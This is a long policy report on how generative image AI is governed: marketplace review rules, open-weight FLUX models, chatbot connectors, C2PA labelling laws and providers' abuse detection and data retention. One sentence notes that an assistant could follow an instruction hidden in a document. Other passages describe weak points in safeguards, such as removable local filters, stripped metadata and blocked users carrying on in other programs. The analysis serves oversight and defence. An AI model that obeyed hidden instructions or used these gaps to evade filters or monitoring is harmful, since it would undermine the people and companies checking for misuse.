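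Slack, the workplace messaging service, focuses on how apps handle customers' messages. Its *Submission guidelines and requirements* asks developers to disclose which model an app uses, how long it keeps data and where it processes it. Developers may not train large language models on Slack data, a ban Slack (2024) made explicit in December 2024. They also may not let AI make decisions with legal, medical or similarly serious effects without human review, so an app could not automatically reject an employee's request for a wheelchair-accessible desk. The guidelines do not require a content filter, perhaps because Slack apps mostly handle text colleagues wrote to each other.

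Google's rules for its Workspace Marketplace, updated in August 2025, apply to an app's content and to user-generated content it hosts (Google, 2025). They prohibit doctored media that misleads people and could cause serious harm. They also prohibit storing or distributing images of children without explicit consent from a parent or guardian. A school photographer with written permission could therefore comply with Google's rules, but not with Black Forest Labs' standard terms.

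Canva, an online design program, gives developers a template for building generative AI apps. The template includes a basic obscenity filter for prompts, according to Canva's *Generative AI app*, but the developer chooses and connects the AI service. Canva's *Submission checklist* covers matters such as login, design, security and translation, but does not mention AI filters. Developers must also accept Canva's terms, which may add rules on content.

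| Store | Filtering of AI output | Way to report bad output | Limits on data | When review happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Exchange | Required, with testing | Support contact | Privacy policy required | Before listing |
| Adobe Express | Required for illegal content | Recommended | None in the AI guidelines | On submission, partly by self-certification |
| Microsoft, Teams apps and agents | Harmful output banned, method left to developer | Required for Teams apps | App must notify users before passing on their content | Before listing, with regular retests of Teams apps |
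| Slack | Not specified | Support contact, with a reply within two business days | No training of language models | Before listing, with later audits |
| Google Workspace | General content rules | Monitored support address | Use only for the app's disclosed purpose, with exceptions | Before listing, with regular reviews of popular apps |
| Canva | Basic prompt filter offered in a template | Not in the checklist | Privacy and security duties shared with developer | Before public release |

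The two Adobe stores have the clearest rules on filtering, and Slack has the clearest on data. A plugin that handles both pictures and confidential messages would need both kinds of rules, but its developer only has to follow those of the stores that list it.

### What store reviews can miss

Slack says in its *FAQ* (November 2025) that its review is a "moment-in-time" check and does not include a review of the code. Developers vouch for their own answers about security and data handling.

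Once Slack has listed an app, its developer cannot change the app's permissions or the server addresses it uses without another review. But the developer controls the server and could replace the model there with a cheaper one without changing the address. Slack requires developers to keep listings accurate and to resubmit an app after a substantial change, but it would have trouble noticing a new model that answered in much the same style. The same applies to any Photoshop plugin that sends pictures to its developer's server.

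Later checks can catch some of these changes. Microsoft regularly retests published Teams apps, and Google regularly reviews the most popular Workspace apps. Google also requires a yearly security assessment for apps that request broad access, such as to all of a user's Gmail messages. Neither company says in these documents how many apps fail, so customers cannot judge how much protection the checks provide. Google tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for the apps they install, but a small firm cannot test whether a developer follows its own privacy policy.

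Many firms also have to decide who may install an app. By default, Slack lets ordinary members install apps with AI assistants, although workspace owners and administrators can change this. With the default setting, an employee could connect a new AI company to her team's conversations before the administrator had heard of the company.

Apps for a single organisation may get no outside review. Google does not review a company's internal apps. According to Canva's *App review process*, an administrator can approve a team app alone, using whatever criteria the team chooses. This is reasonable for a program that fetches product photographs from the company's own archive. But if a marketing department hires a freelancer to build an image generator, the person who approves it may know nothing about content filters.

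Developers can also sell plugins on their own websites. In the forum thread *Premiere Pro plugin distribution*, a developer described a plugin that would automatically obscure sensitive areas in video, using a model trained partly on explicit images. The developer asked whether Adobe's policies allowed this and whether those policies applied outside Adobe's marketplace. Bruce Bullis, whose reply the forum marks as the correct answer, had "no idea" about either question and suggested asking the Exchange team. Adobe may well have an answer, but a developer trying to follow the rules could not easily find it.

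The effect of removing a plugin depends on where it runs. Slack can revoke an app's access if its developer doesn't respond about a security issue, and the app then stops working for everyone. Canva's *Shared responsibility model for the Connect APIs* warns that Canva can cut off access to its APIs. Google can disable an app and even delete the developer's Google account. These companies can do this because the apps need a live connection to their servers.

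A Photoshop plugin already installed on a designer's computer may need only Photoshop and its developer's server to work. If Adobe removed the plugin from Adobe Exchange for generating illegal pictures, new customers would no longer find it there, but the designer's copy could keep working. She might not learn that Adobe had removed it, or why.

### Models that run on the user's own computer

A plugin can also send pictures to a model running on the same machine, such as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. One open-weight model is FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], which Black Forest Labs released in 2025 for editing images from typed instructions. Another version, FLUX.1 Kontext [pro], runs on the company's servers.

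NVIDIA's *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev* (2025) includes Black Forest Labs' safety statement, which describes separate protections for the model on the company's servers and the downloadable version. On the servers, filters from another company, Hive, check for child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and developers who use the API cannot adjust or remove these filters. Black Forest Labs also supplies filters alongside the code for the downloadable model, but anyone who can edit that code can leave them out.

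Some safeguards are part of the downloaded model. Black Forest Labs filtered sexual content out of the training data and then trained the model further to resist abuse. Outside testers tried to produce abusive images with 21 versions of the two models. The company reported that the final downloadable version resisted abuse better than similar open-weight models, but its statement gives no scores. A skilled user can retrain an open-weight model and weaken that resistance.

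The model's non-commercial licence requires users to run filters or review the output manually. Black Forest Labs may approach "known deployers" at random to check that they do. This could work for a website that offers the model, since Black Forest Labs can find the site and test it. But the company has no obvious way to find a man who downloaded the model to make nude pictures of a colleague on his laptop. Even if it found him, he could switch the filter on just for the inspection, or claim that looking at each picture himself counted as manual review.

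Businesses that host a downloadable FLUX model face stricter conditions under Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), last revised on 26 August. They must filter content or review each output for unlawful or infringing material before passing it on, even privately. Black Forest Labs can require them to use filters it supplies or endorses, and can order them to delete the model. They must report data such as the number of images they generate, and may have to install software that tracks usage.

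Suppose a photo-book company in Lyon runs FLUX on its own servers and reports 40,000 images a month. Black Forest Labs can use that number to bill the company correctly, but not to tell whether the images show birthday cakes or fake police mugshots. Black Forest Labs acknowledges in its terms that it has "no control" over its customers' filtering. If a customer lies, Black Forest Labs will probably find out only after somebody complains.

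Adobe Express also exempts add-on developers from certifying compliance with the content rules if users install and run a local model themselves. The developer has no control over that model, so a certificate would mean little, but without one Adobe has no assurance that any filter is running.

There are good reasons to allow such plugins anyway. The designer who asked Adobe how it kept confidential files from Google would have a much simpler answer with a local model. She could disconnect from the internet and see whether the plugin still worked. This would not rule out later uploads, but a cautious designer could stay offline for the whole job.

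Local models also give professionals more freedom. A retoucher on a crime drama can add a body to an alley without the risk that one of three companies' filters will block the request. A local model also won't be removed from a menu halfway through a campaign, although Black Forest Labs' commercial terms allow it to order a business to stop using one. Researchers can look for weaknesses without sending an API thousands of suspicious requests that might get them banned. Black Forest Labs said it released the model to enable outside research.

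Local filters can only prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse. If Adobe banned local-model plugins from its stores, it would achieve little more, because people intent on misuse could run the same model outside Photoshop, and designers who work with confidential files would lose a convenient tool.

### When a chatbot operates the design program

Plugins can bring an outside model into a design program, and outside assistants can also use the design program's tools. May (2026), in *You can now plug Adobe straight into ChatGPT*, reported in August that Photoshop, Premiere and some 70 other tools had become available inside ChatGPT. The article's illustration shows a user asking Adobe to "polish my pickleball pics" and getting a grid of photographs.

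Many connections of this kind use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI assistants to other software. Canva offers one. If a baker asks an assistant for a poster in her shop's colours, the request works roughly like this:

1. She connects her Canva account to the assistant and approves the access it asks for. Canva issues a token, a digital key that lets the assistant act for her within those limits.
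2. The assistant's model reads a list of the tools that Canva offers and picks one that generates designs.
3. The assistant sends Canva a request with her instructions and the token.
4. Canva checks what she is allowed to use, creates the design and deducts any credits. This can take up to a minute.
5. Canva returns the design, and the assistant shows it to her.

Both companies' rules apply. The assistant's terms govern the conversation, and Canva presents its own terms when the baker connects her account. Canva's *Usage policy* adds rules for companies that build such connections. An assistant may open only what its user could open herself. If the baker shares her customised assistant with an employee, he must log in with his own Canva account. The assistant may not collect designs in the background unless she has opted in, and nobody may use them to train outside AI models.

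Canva's *Prohibited use* bans mass extraction of designs, reverse engineering, building a competing product and training AI. These rules protect Canva's business and its customers' files. Neither document covers harmful pictures, so Canva presumably relies on its general terms for those.

Each company can filter only what it receives. If a man tells an assistant he wants to humiliate a former colleague, then asks it to cut her face out of a photograph, place it against a grey wall and add a height chart, the design company may receive three ordinary editing requests. The assistant's provider also receives his reason and can refuse. In this respect, editing through an outside assistant is safer than editing in Photoshop, where a model provider rarely learns what an edit is for. But he can easily keep his reason to himself, and then neither company knows more than it would if he had used Photoshop.

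The records are split the same way. The assistant's provider has the conversation, while the design company has the requests that reached its tools and the files those tools produced. An investigator would need both sets of records to reconstruct what happened. An agency's IT manager might have neither if the designer had connected a personal ChatGPT account.

Canva expects its partners to monitor and limit abuse, and to keep different users' sessions separate in their logs. It acknowledges that it "cannot continuously monitor" some of what partners do, so it may ask for evidence or carry out an audit. It can also block an assistant that breaks the rules. This is a serious threat to a small start-up, but Canva would find it harder to block a chatbot that many of its customers use every day.

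Microsoft and Canva differ on when an assistant must ask permission. Microsoft requires agents in its marketplace to get the user's explicit permission before they contact an MCP server. Canva accepts a typed request as permission to retrieve specific content. Canva's rule is more convenient because users don't have to confirm what they have already asked for. Microsoft's rule lets users stop an assistant that has misunderstood them or followed an instruction hidden in a document, but only if they read the permission request before approving it.

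## Mandatory labels on AI-generated and AI-edited content

Filters, settings and permission requests no longer matter once a picture leaves the program that made it, because the client or newspaper reader who sees it next has only the file or a copy on a website. Since 2 August 2026, California has required the companies behind large image, video and audio generators to put a hidden label in their output, and the EU AI Act has a similar requirement. Adobe now labels files automatically, and customers cannot turn the labels off.

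### How C2PA metadata works

Suppose the designer has swapped the wine glass for a champagne flute and exports the picture for the restaurant. The hidden label she sends along is C2PA metadata, which works roughly like this:

1. Adobe's software records the details of the edit, such as the app, the model and the time.
2. The software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data. Any later change to the data would produce a different code.
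3. It signs the record and the hash with a digital key that outsiders do not have.
4. It stores the signed record in the file, next to the pixels.
5. The restaurant can open the file in a C2PA reader, such as Adobe's Inspect tool. The reader checks the signature and recalculates the hash to find out whether anyone has changed the picture since.

If someone makes the flute taller in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the two codes will no longer match. A program that supports C2PA can add a new record and keep the old one. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, a picture assembled from several sources gets its own record, which includes the history of each source.

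The signature makes the record hard to forge but does not keep it in the file. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) notes that people can easily delete metadata and that social media platforms often strip it automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A screenshot does not include the record either. If the record is missing, the restaurant cannot tell whether the picture is an untouched photograph or a copy of a generated one.

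There are three other common ways to mark a picture:

| Mark | Where it is | Who can read it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | In the file, beside the pixels | Anyone with a C2PA reader | Easy to remove, even by accident |
| Invisible watermark | In the pixels, as changes too small to notice | Anyone with the matching detector | Some companies keep the detector to themselves |
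| Fingerprint | In a database, as a code calculated from the picture | Anyone who can search the database | Works only if someone stored the code |
| Visible label | On the picture or beside it | Anyone who looks | Easy to crop out, and may spoil the picture |

These methods work better together. A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the pixels, and a fingerprint can help someone find a C2PA record that is no longer in the file. Adobe was already using fingerprints this way in 2025, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues.

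### What 50 image generators did before the laws applied

Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested 50 widely used image generators in 2025. They chose the generators mainly from the top results in Google and Apple's App Store and from popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They asked each generator for at least two images, one of "A PhD student" and one obvious deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. When a generator would not produce an image of Trump, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched the images for hidden marks and read the companies' documentation.

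Of the 50 image generators studied, 19 (38%) added machine-readable marks, though five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks, with Google's Gemini using both. Only nine put a visible label on the image, and users of five of these could remove it by changing a setting or paying for a subscription.

Eight of the 10 generators that ran on their company's own model had a machine-readable mark, compared with 11 of the 40 that used another company's model. Some marks seem to be lost when a model is integrated into another company's product. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use an open-source watermark in some of their models. The researchers found it in six generators whose makers didn't mention it, but could not find it in many others that relied on models from the same two companies. Those integrators may have left it out deliberately,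 or may not have known about it.

The sample contains few embedded features, so 38% is a poor estimate for software like Photoshop. Adobe's Firefly and Canva's image generator both had marks. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that companies neither mention nor let outsiders detect. None of these generators was breaking the new laws, which had not yet taken effect, but many of their makers had a lot to do to comply before August 2026.

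### California's AI Transparency Act

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was due to take effect in January 2026, but an amendment of October 2025 delayed it to August. It applies to any company that produces a generative AI system with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and makes it publicly available in California. Such a company must do three things:

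- It must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that its system creates. As far as is feasible and reasonable, this has to convey the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier.
- It must offer users the option of a visible label.
- It must provide a free tool that detects content from its own system, without collecting personal information from the people who use it.

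The Act does not require hidden disclosures in text, so a letter that an assistant drafts in Word does not need one. It is less clear whether edited photographs do. The rule on visible labels covers content that the system "created or altered", but the rule on hidden disclosures covers only content it "created". Yet the hidden disclosure must give the time of the content's "creation or alteration", which suggests lawmakers had edits in mind too.

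The hidden disclosure must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Metadata alone hardly meets this standard, so a cautious company would add a watermark or fingerprint, although the Act does not specifically require either.

A company that licenses its system to others must require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add the hidden disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has modified the system to remove this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Suppose the photo-book company in Lyon runs FLUX on its own servers and removes the labelling code to make its files smaller. If the Act applies to Black Forest Labs and the developer finds out on Monday morning, it must revoke the licence by Friday morning. The Act doesn't give the photo-book company a chance to repair the code first.

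The clause works less well when an integrator uses a model through an API. The photo-book company cannot modify a model on Black Forest Labs' servers, but its own software could drop the metadata when it places a picture in an album. The company could argue that it had complied with the clause because the model could still label its output, even though none of its customers received a label. The 96-hour deadline also starts only when the provider discovers the change, and the Act does not require providers to look for such changes.

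Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that went without labels for 30 days would owe at least $150,000, which is a lot for a start-up but very little for Google. California's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue to collect the penalties. They can also ask a court to stop a licensee that keeps using a system after losing its licence.

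From January 2027, websites that offer generative models for download may not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures. This could greatly affect open-weight models, since only two of the 10 models and apps on Hugging Face in the 2025 study marked any of their images. But someone who has already downloaded an unmarked model can keep using it.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act divides labelling duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company that offers the finished generative AI system, so it can be an integrator. It must mark the system's output in a machine-readable format. The deployer, an organisation or person using the system professionally, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual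 turnover.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers more time to add machine-readable marks to systems already on the market. Adobe began its roll-out in August without using any extra time.

Unlike California's law, Article 50 covers generated text. But providers do not have to mark output if the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. Correcting the grammar of a letter or reducing the noise in a dark photograph would almost certainly qualify for this exemption, but replacing a wine glass with a champagne flute probably would not.

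Photoshop's developers would struggle to apply this exception because the same tool can remove a speck of dust or a person. To label only substantial changes, the software would have to determine how each edit changed the picture's meaning. Labeling every use of the tool is much easier. Providers also have good reason to label too much, because they can be fined for a missing label but not for an unnecessary one.

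### Who labels a Gemini edit in Photoshop

When a designer uses Google's model inside Photoshop, Adobe probably has the main duty under EU law to mark the output as AI-generated. Article 50 of the AI Act applies to AI systems, not to the models behind them. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that a company that builds a product on another company's API normally has to ensure that the output is marked. That company can rely on a mark the model already adds, or add its own.

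It is less clear which company California's law covers. The law applies to whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system, which describes Google and could also describe Adobe, since Adobe built the feature. In practice, Adobe attaches C2PA metadata to results from the third-party models it supports in its tools. Google also puts an invisible watermark in images from some of its models, so the champagne flute may carry marks from both companies.

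Edits made through a plugin could go unlabeled. If the plugin sends the photograph to its developer's server, Adobe may not know that a generative model was involved. Any label would then depend on the plugin's developer or the model provider.

It is harder to determine who must visibly disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. That describes the agency better than Adobe. Adobe apparently takes a similar view, since it does not add visible labels automatically and tells organisations that the law may require them to add labels where they publish. Rijsbosch and colleagues, however, treat the company that offers the tool as the deployer and conclude that end users have no duties.

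The agency may need to label more than it expects. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic pictures of existing objects and places that would falsely appear authentic. Read literally, this could cover an advertisement with an imaginary champagne flute on a real restaurant's table. The Act has lighter rules for evidently artistic or fictional works, but these would help the makers of a crime drama more than an advertiser.

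### Adobe's automatic labels

Adobe introduced the labels gradually during August 2026 in Creative Cloud, Document Cloud, Firefly and its marketing software. They cover images, video, audio and text. Adobe does not add labels to older files, although some apps, including the web version of Firefly, were already labelling content before the rollout.

Adobe attaches the metadata when someone uses a "qualifying" generative tool, but not when they use "traditional AI-powered features". Its FAQ does not list the tools in either group, so a photographer who wants to avoid labels has to work out which group a tool belongs to.

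The automatic labels are separate from Photoshop's optional Content Credentials, which record the editing history only if the user turns them on. The two are easy to confuse because Adobe also gives the name Content Credentials to the record it attaches to results from third-party models. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, describes a test of Photoshop 2027 with both credential settings on "None". After he used Generative Fill, every JPEG, PNG and WebP file he exported still carried the AI record. Only a BMP file lacked it, because that format has no place for the record. Photoshop did not warn him until he exported the picture.

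### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

On 24 November 2026, The Verge and PetaPixel reported that The New York Times had emailed freelance photographers, telling them to avoid Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. According to Brinsa, the email came from Meaghan Looram, the director of photography, and Josh Haner, a deputy in the photo department. The instruction covered version 28.0.0 and all later updates, at least for now. Graham James, a Times spokesperson, confirmed it to both publications.

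The email warned that photographers might use AI without noticing and that metadata could label their pictures as AI-generated. It did not name the functions involved. Brinsa found no report of Photoshop altering or mislabelling a Times photograph, so the instruction seems to have been a precaution. Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions by the time The Verge published its article, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*.

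The Times had reason to be careful. In 2025 it told readers that it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs and makes only minimal adjustments to colour, according to a Verge report quoted by Slashdot. In May 2026 it reminded freelancers that they may not submit anything "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI, Dupré reported for Futurism. Earlier that month, the paper had corrected an article containing a quote invented by AI, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). A photographer who used a generative tool without noticing could break the paper's rules and leave a record of it in the file.

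The paper does not object to such records in general. It was a founding member of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes them, and in 2021 it built a prototype that traced a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication. PetaPixel reported that the paper's support for this kind of metadata had not changed.

Avoiding Photoshop 2027 is not a reliable way to avoid the labels. Adobe began adding them in August, before it released the 2027 version, so the 2026 version may add them too. The Remove tool's "Auto" mode, which can use generative AI without the user selecting it, has also been in Photoshop since October 2024.

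Photoshop 2027 adds more ways to use generative AI by mistake. One new feature enlarges pictures with generative AI, which a photographer might consider a technical step, like resizing. According to Adobe's release notes, the Remove tool can also now run without an internet connection on certain Windows computers. On those computers, a tool that works offline may still use generative AI.

Brinsa defends the ban because a photographer can check a version number in five seconds, even on deadline, but cannot always tell how a tool works, which is a good argument for a temporary rule. Over time, the photo desk could do more by running every submitted file through a C2PA reader, which would find a label from either version. It could also tell photographers to switch off generative AI in the Remove tool. Adobe could clearly mark every generative tool in the menus and warn photographers before the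 edit instead of at export.

### Why the label may not match the picture

Adobe's metadata records that someone used a generative tool. It does not measure how much the tool changed, or whether the change misleads anyone. Four edits to a news photograph illustrate the difference:

| Edit | AI label | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a protester with Generative Fill | Yes | Shows someone who was not there |
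| Removing a speck of dust with a generative tool | Yes | Almost none |
| Adding a protester with Generative Fill, then deleting the new layer | Possibly | None |
| Removing a real protester by hand, by copying nearby pixels | No | Hides someone who was there |

Software that reads C2PA metadata can show an AI label on a news photo because an AI tool removed a speck of dust, but show none on a photo that someone falsified by hand. AI labels aren't meant to detect manual fakery, but people who get used to them may start to treat unlabelled pictures as genuine.

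Users have complained about several labels that seemed wrong to them, but some of these labels match Adobe's documentation. One person reported that photographs edited with Lightroom's Generative Remove kept the AI label even with Content Credentials turned off. A moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was by design and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small repairs.

Other reports are harder to judge. One experienced forum user wrote that Photoshop adds the record after any generative use, even if the user has deleted the AI content. This fits Adobe's statement that the label depends on whether a tool was used, but Adobe does not explain what happens when the user deletes the result. Another user said that Photoshop 27.8 let him decline the record after he used Generative Remove. That contradicts Adobe's rule that nobody can switch the label off, unless he was looking at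 the optional Content Credentials or the roll-out had not yet reached him. According to Brinsa, no Adobe employee had joined the discussion.

The most worrying complaint came from a professional photographer in November 2026. He said that Instagram had begun putting AI labels on his clients' pictures, even though he had worked directly from the files his camera produced. Photoshop 2026 had also told him during export that an AI-generated image was involved. If his account is complete, the label was wrong. But a file can also inherit a label from something placed in it, because Adobe keeps the history of each source. A studio logo or background made with AI years ago might have triggered the label if it carried a record. Outsiders would need the original files to determine the cause.

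The Verge suggested that even older features, such as automated selection, might now count as AI. Based on Adobe's documentation, automated selection is unlikely to trigger a label, since selecting part of a picture does not generate anything. But the photographers' confusion is understandable, because Adobe publishes no list of the tools that trigger a label.

### What platforms do with the metadata

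Readers rarely inspect metadata, so most will see only what a website displays. In 2024, Meta used industry markers in files to label pictures "Made with AI", including photographs that people had only retouched with AI tools. Photographers complained, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September, for pictures it identified as edited with AI, it moved the label into a menu. It kept the label visible on pictures it identified as AI-generated.

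Palmer, the photojournalist who wanted a "Photoshop Neutral", worries that generated images make people doubt real photographs. Carelessly labeling real photographs as AI-generated or AI-edited would also make people doubt them.

Labels can also disappear when an image is published. LinkedIn says it shows an icon on any image that carries Content Credentials. When Brinsa uploaded a Photoshop export with the AI record, the icon appeared while he was writing the post but was missing once he had published it. An image generated with Firefly kept its icon. Two images on one platform cannot show how often labels are lost, but they do show that a published image may lack a visible label even when the uploaded file contained one.

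China already requires platforms to check uploaded files for AI labels and display a notice, and it forbids anyone to remove the labels maliciously. California's platform duties begin in January 2027 and cover social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. These platforms will have to detect metadata that follows widely adopted standards, show users where content came from, and not knowingly strip the metadata if they can technically avoid it. The Act's platform rules do not forbid individuals to post a screenshot instead.

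These platforms must tell users when the metadata reliably indicates that AI generated or "substantially altered" a picture. Adobe's automatic metadata distinguishes generated pictures from modified ones, but Adobe does not list the extent of the change among the details it records. A platform that receives a press photograph marked "modified" may therefore be unable to tell from the label whether the photographer removed a speck of dust or added a protester.

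## How misuse is detected and acted on

A label can show readers that AI was involved in a picture, but it does not stop the picture's maker from making another. To prevent further misuse, a company has to notice the misuse, connect it to an account and restrict that account. The model provider and the integrator each have only part of the information needed to do this.

### What each company can see

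A presentation program might have 2 million users, 40 of whom use its image feature to harass people. The model provider may see all 2 million as one customer, because every request arrives through the integrator's account. The harassers are hard to pick out of that traffic, and closing the account would cut off all the other users too. The integrator can tell its users apart, but it cannot see that one of them used the same model in another company's program and lost his account there.

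A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms that those deal with, but little beyond that. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this limit the "accountability horizon". The paper suggests that providers could ask new customers about their purposes, as banks do, and monitor how people use their services, but warns that such measures extend a provider's knowledge by only one or two steps along the supply chain.

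Embedded features can easily involve more steps than that. A small software company might reach OpenAI's models through another company's gateway and sell its program to an agency, whose freelancers use it on pictures for clients. OpenAI would be four steps away from the freelancer who types the prompt.

### Identifying the user behind a request

The scrambled user codes that OpenAI recommends attaching to each request are meant to solve part of this problem. As of November 2026, OpenAI describes three things that can follow:

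- If a user's requests look suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks. The user notices only a delay, unless the check fails.
- If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the code, and all later requests that carry it fail.
- If an integrator's account as a whole repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts the whole organisation off from the model.

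An integrator therefore has a strong reason to send the codes even though OpenAI does not require them. Without them, a few users could cause all the others to lose access.

The published criteria for blocking a code concern suspicious biology and chemistry. OpenAI has a similar process for hacking and also recommends using the codes to trace child abuse material. It describes no equivalent procedure for a user who harasses a neighbour, so the integrator would probably have to catch that user itself.

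Wrong decisions can be hard to reverse. OpenAI describes a temporary suspension after human review and warnings in its rules on hacking, but says in its rules on biology and chemistry that it currently cannot unblock a user's code. If OpenAI wrongly blocked a chemistry teacher who was writing a worksheet, her software company could restore her access by giving her a new code. But OpenAI also asks integrators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the company might risk its own access by helping her.

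Each integrator creates its own codes, so a person normally has different codes in different programs. This protects privacy, because OpenAI cannot easily link one person's activity across programs. It also means that someone whose code OpenAI has blocked in a photo editor can carry on in a presentation program.

Companies in the middle of the chain have to cooperate too. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (September 2026) explains how software companies that use its gateway can pass codes on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Adobe does not mention any such code in its description of what Photoshop sends to Google.

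According to Microsoft (July 2025), when it suspects abuse on Azure, it notifies the integrator and usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or keeps happening. If the integrator does nothing, Microsoft may suspend its access. This protects honest integrators from suddenly losing service, but the abusive user may be able to continue while the two companies correspond.

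### Matching uploads against known abuse images

Companies share more information about child sexual abuse images than about any other kind of misuse covered here. They do this with perceptual hashes, which, unlike the hashes in C2PA metadata, stay similar enough to match after someone resizes or compresses the image.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* (August 2026) advises integrators on how to check uploaded pictures for known child abuse images. The integrator calculates a hash for each picture and compares it with a list from an organisation such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. If the hash is on the list, the integrator can block the picture, keep a record and report the user. With such a list, the integrator does not have to collect abuse images itself.

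According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025), Black Forest Labs joined the IWF in March 2025 and gained access to its list, which then held more than 2.7 million hashes. Small software companies can also get access, and OpenAI points them to a version of the IWF's service that takes little technical expertise to install.

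Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already identified. It suits editing features, where an abuser may start from an existing picture. The IWF's interim chief executive, Derek Ray-Hill, said in the announcement that AI abuse material exploits images of real victims. Hash matching doesn't help when someone uploads a harmless school photograph or types only a prompt. For new images, OpenAI recommends classifiers from Google and the non-profit Thorn. Because classifiers make mistakes, OpenAI also recommends that people review the most serious alerts.

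OpenAI's free moderation model, which WaveSpeedAI recommends as a first filter, checks only text for sexual content involving minors, and OpenAI warns that the model is no substitute for dedicated detection. A photo editor that relied on it to screen uploads for child sexual abuse would have no working check.

### How long providers keep prompts

Other kinds of misuse can be detected only by looking at several requests together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* (August 2026) describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may suggest a planned attack.

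Detecting such a pattern requires keeping the first conversation until the second one happens. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it necessary to prevent harm. The logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Stored logs also help when passwords or API keys are stolen. Without the logs, an integrator whose key was stolen would look responsible for the misuse. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from its business customers, and it says such cases are hard to detect without monitoring for unusual traffic.

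Many businesses nevertheless want the provider to keep none of their data, an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists customers' reasons, which are mostly practical. A firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers, change its contracts and audit the new supplier. Some firms also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as confidential legal documents or drug safety reports, and for them even a careful reviewer at an AI company is an outsider.

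OpenAI offers approved customers either zero retention or "modified abuse monitoring", which keeps their content out of the abuse logs but lets other features store data. Customers with either option become responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also applies extra blocks to individual hacking-related requests from zero-retention customers, and the error can appear when half the answer is already on the screen. A provider that cannot review requests later has to screen them more strictly when they arrive, so a security engineer at a bank with zero retention may get more refusals than one at a firm that accepts ordinary logs. Microsoft offers some Azure customers a similar exemption and warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

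A customer can also end up with reduced monitoring because it wants its data stored nearby. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for one of its alternatives to the ordinary logs before they can store data outside the United States. If the photo-book company in Lyon used an OpenAI model and wanted European storage, it would have to apply for one of these alternatives even if it didn't mind OpenAI's staff reading its logs.

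The one exception to zero retention is that OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for manual review, whatever the customer has chosen. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases.

### The dispute over retention in 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of data retention, even for business customers that normally had none. Anthropic argued that it could not catch attacks spread over many requests and accounts if it discarded each request immediately. In an August risk report quoted by The Next Web, it admitted that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

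On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns in content that stays on the customer's own storage. Axios contrasted OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's in the headline of *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The Next Web reported that Microsoft was among the early testers and that The Wall Street Journal read the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

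Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alongside Fable 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). It had consulted more than 100 customers, including large American banks, so it probably began this work before OpenAI's announcement.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | Who or what reviews them | Can it find patterns across requests? |
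|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI, normally up to 30 days | Software and OpenAI staff | Yes |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere, apart from suspected child abuse images | Software, one request at a time | No |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | On the customer's storage | Software, then the customer | Yes |
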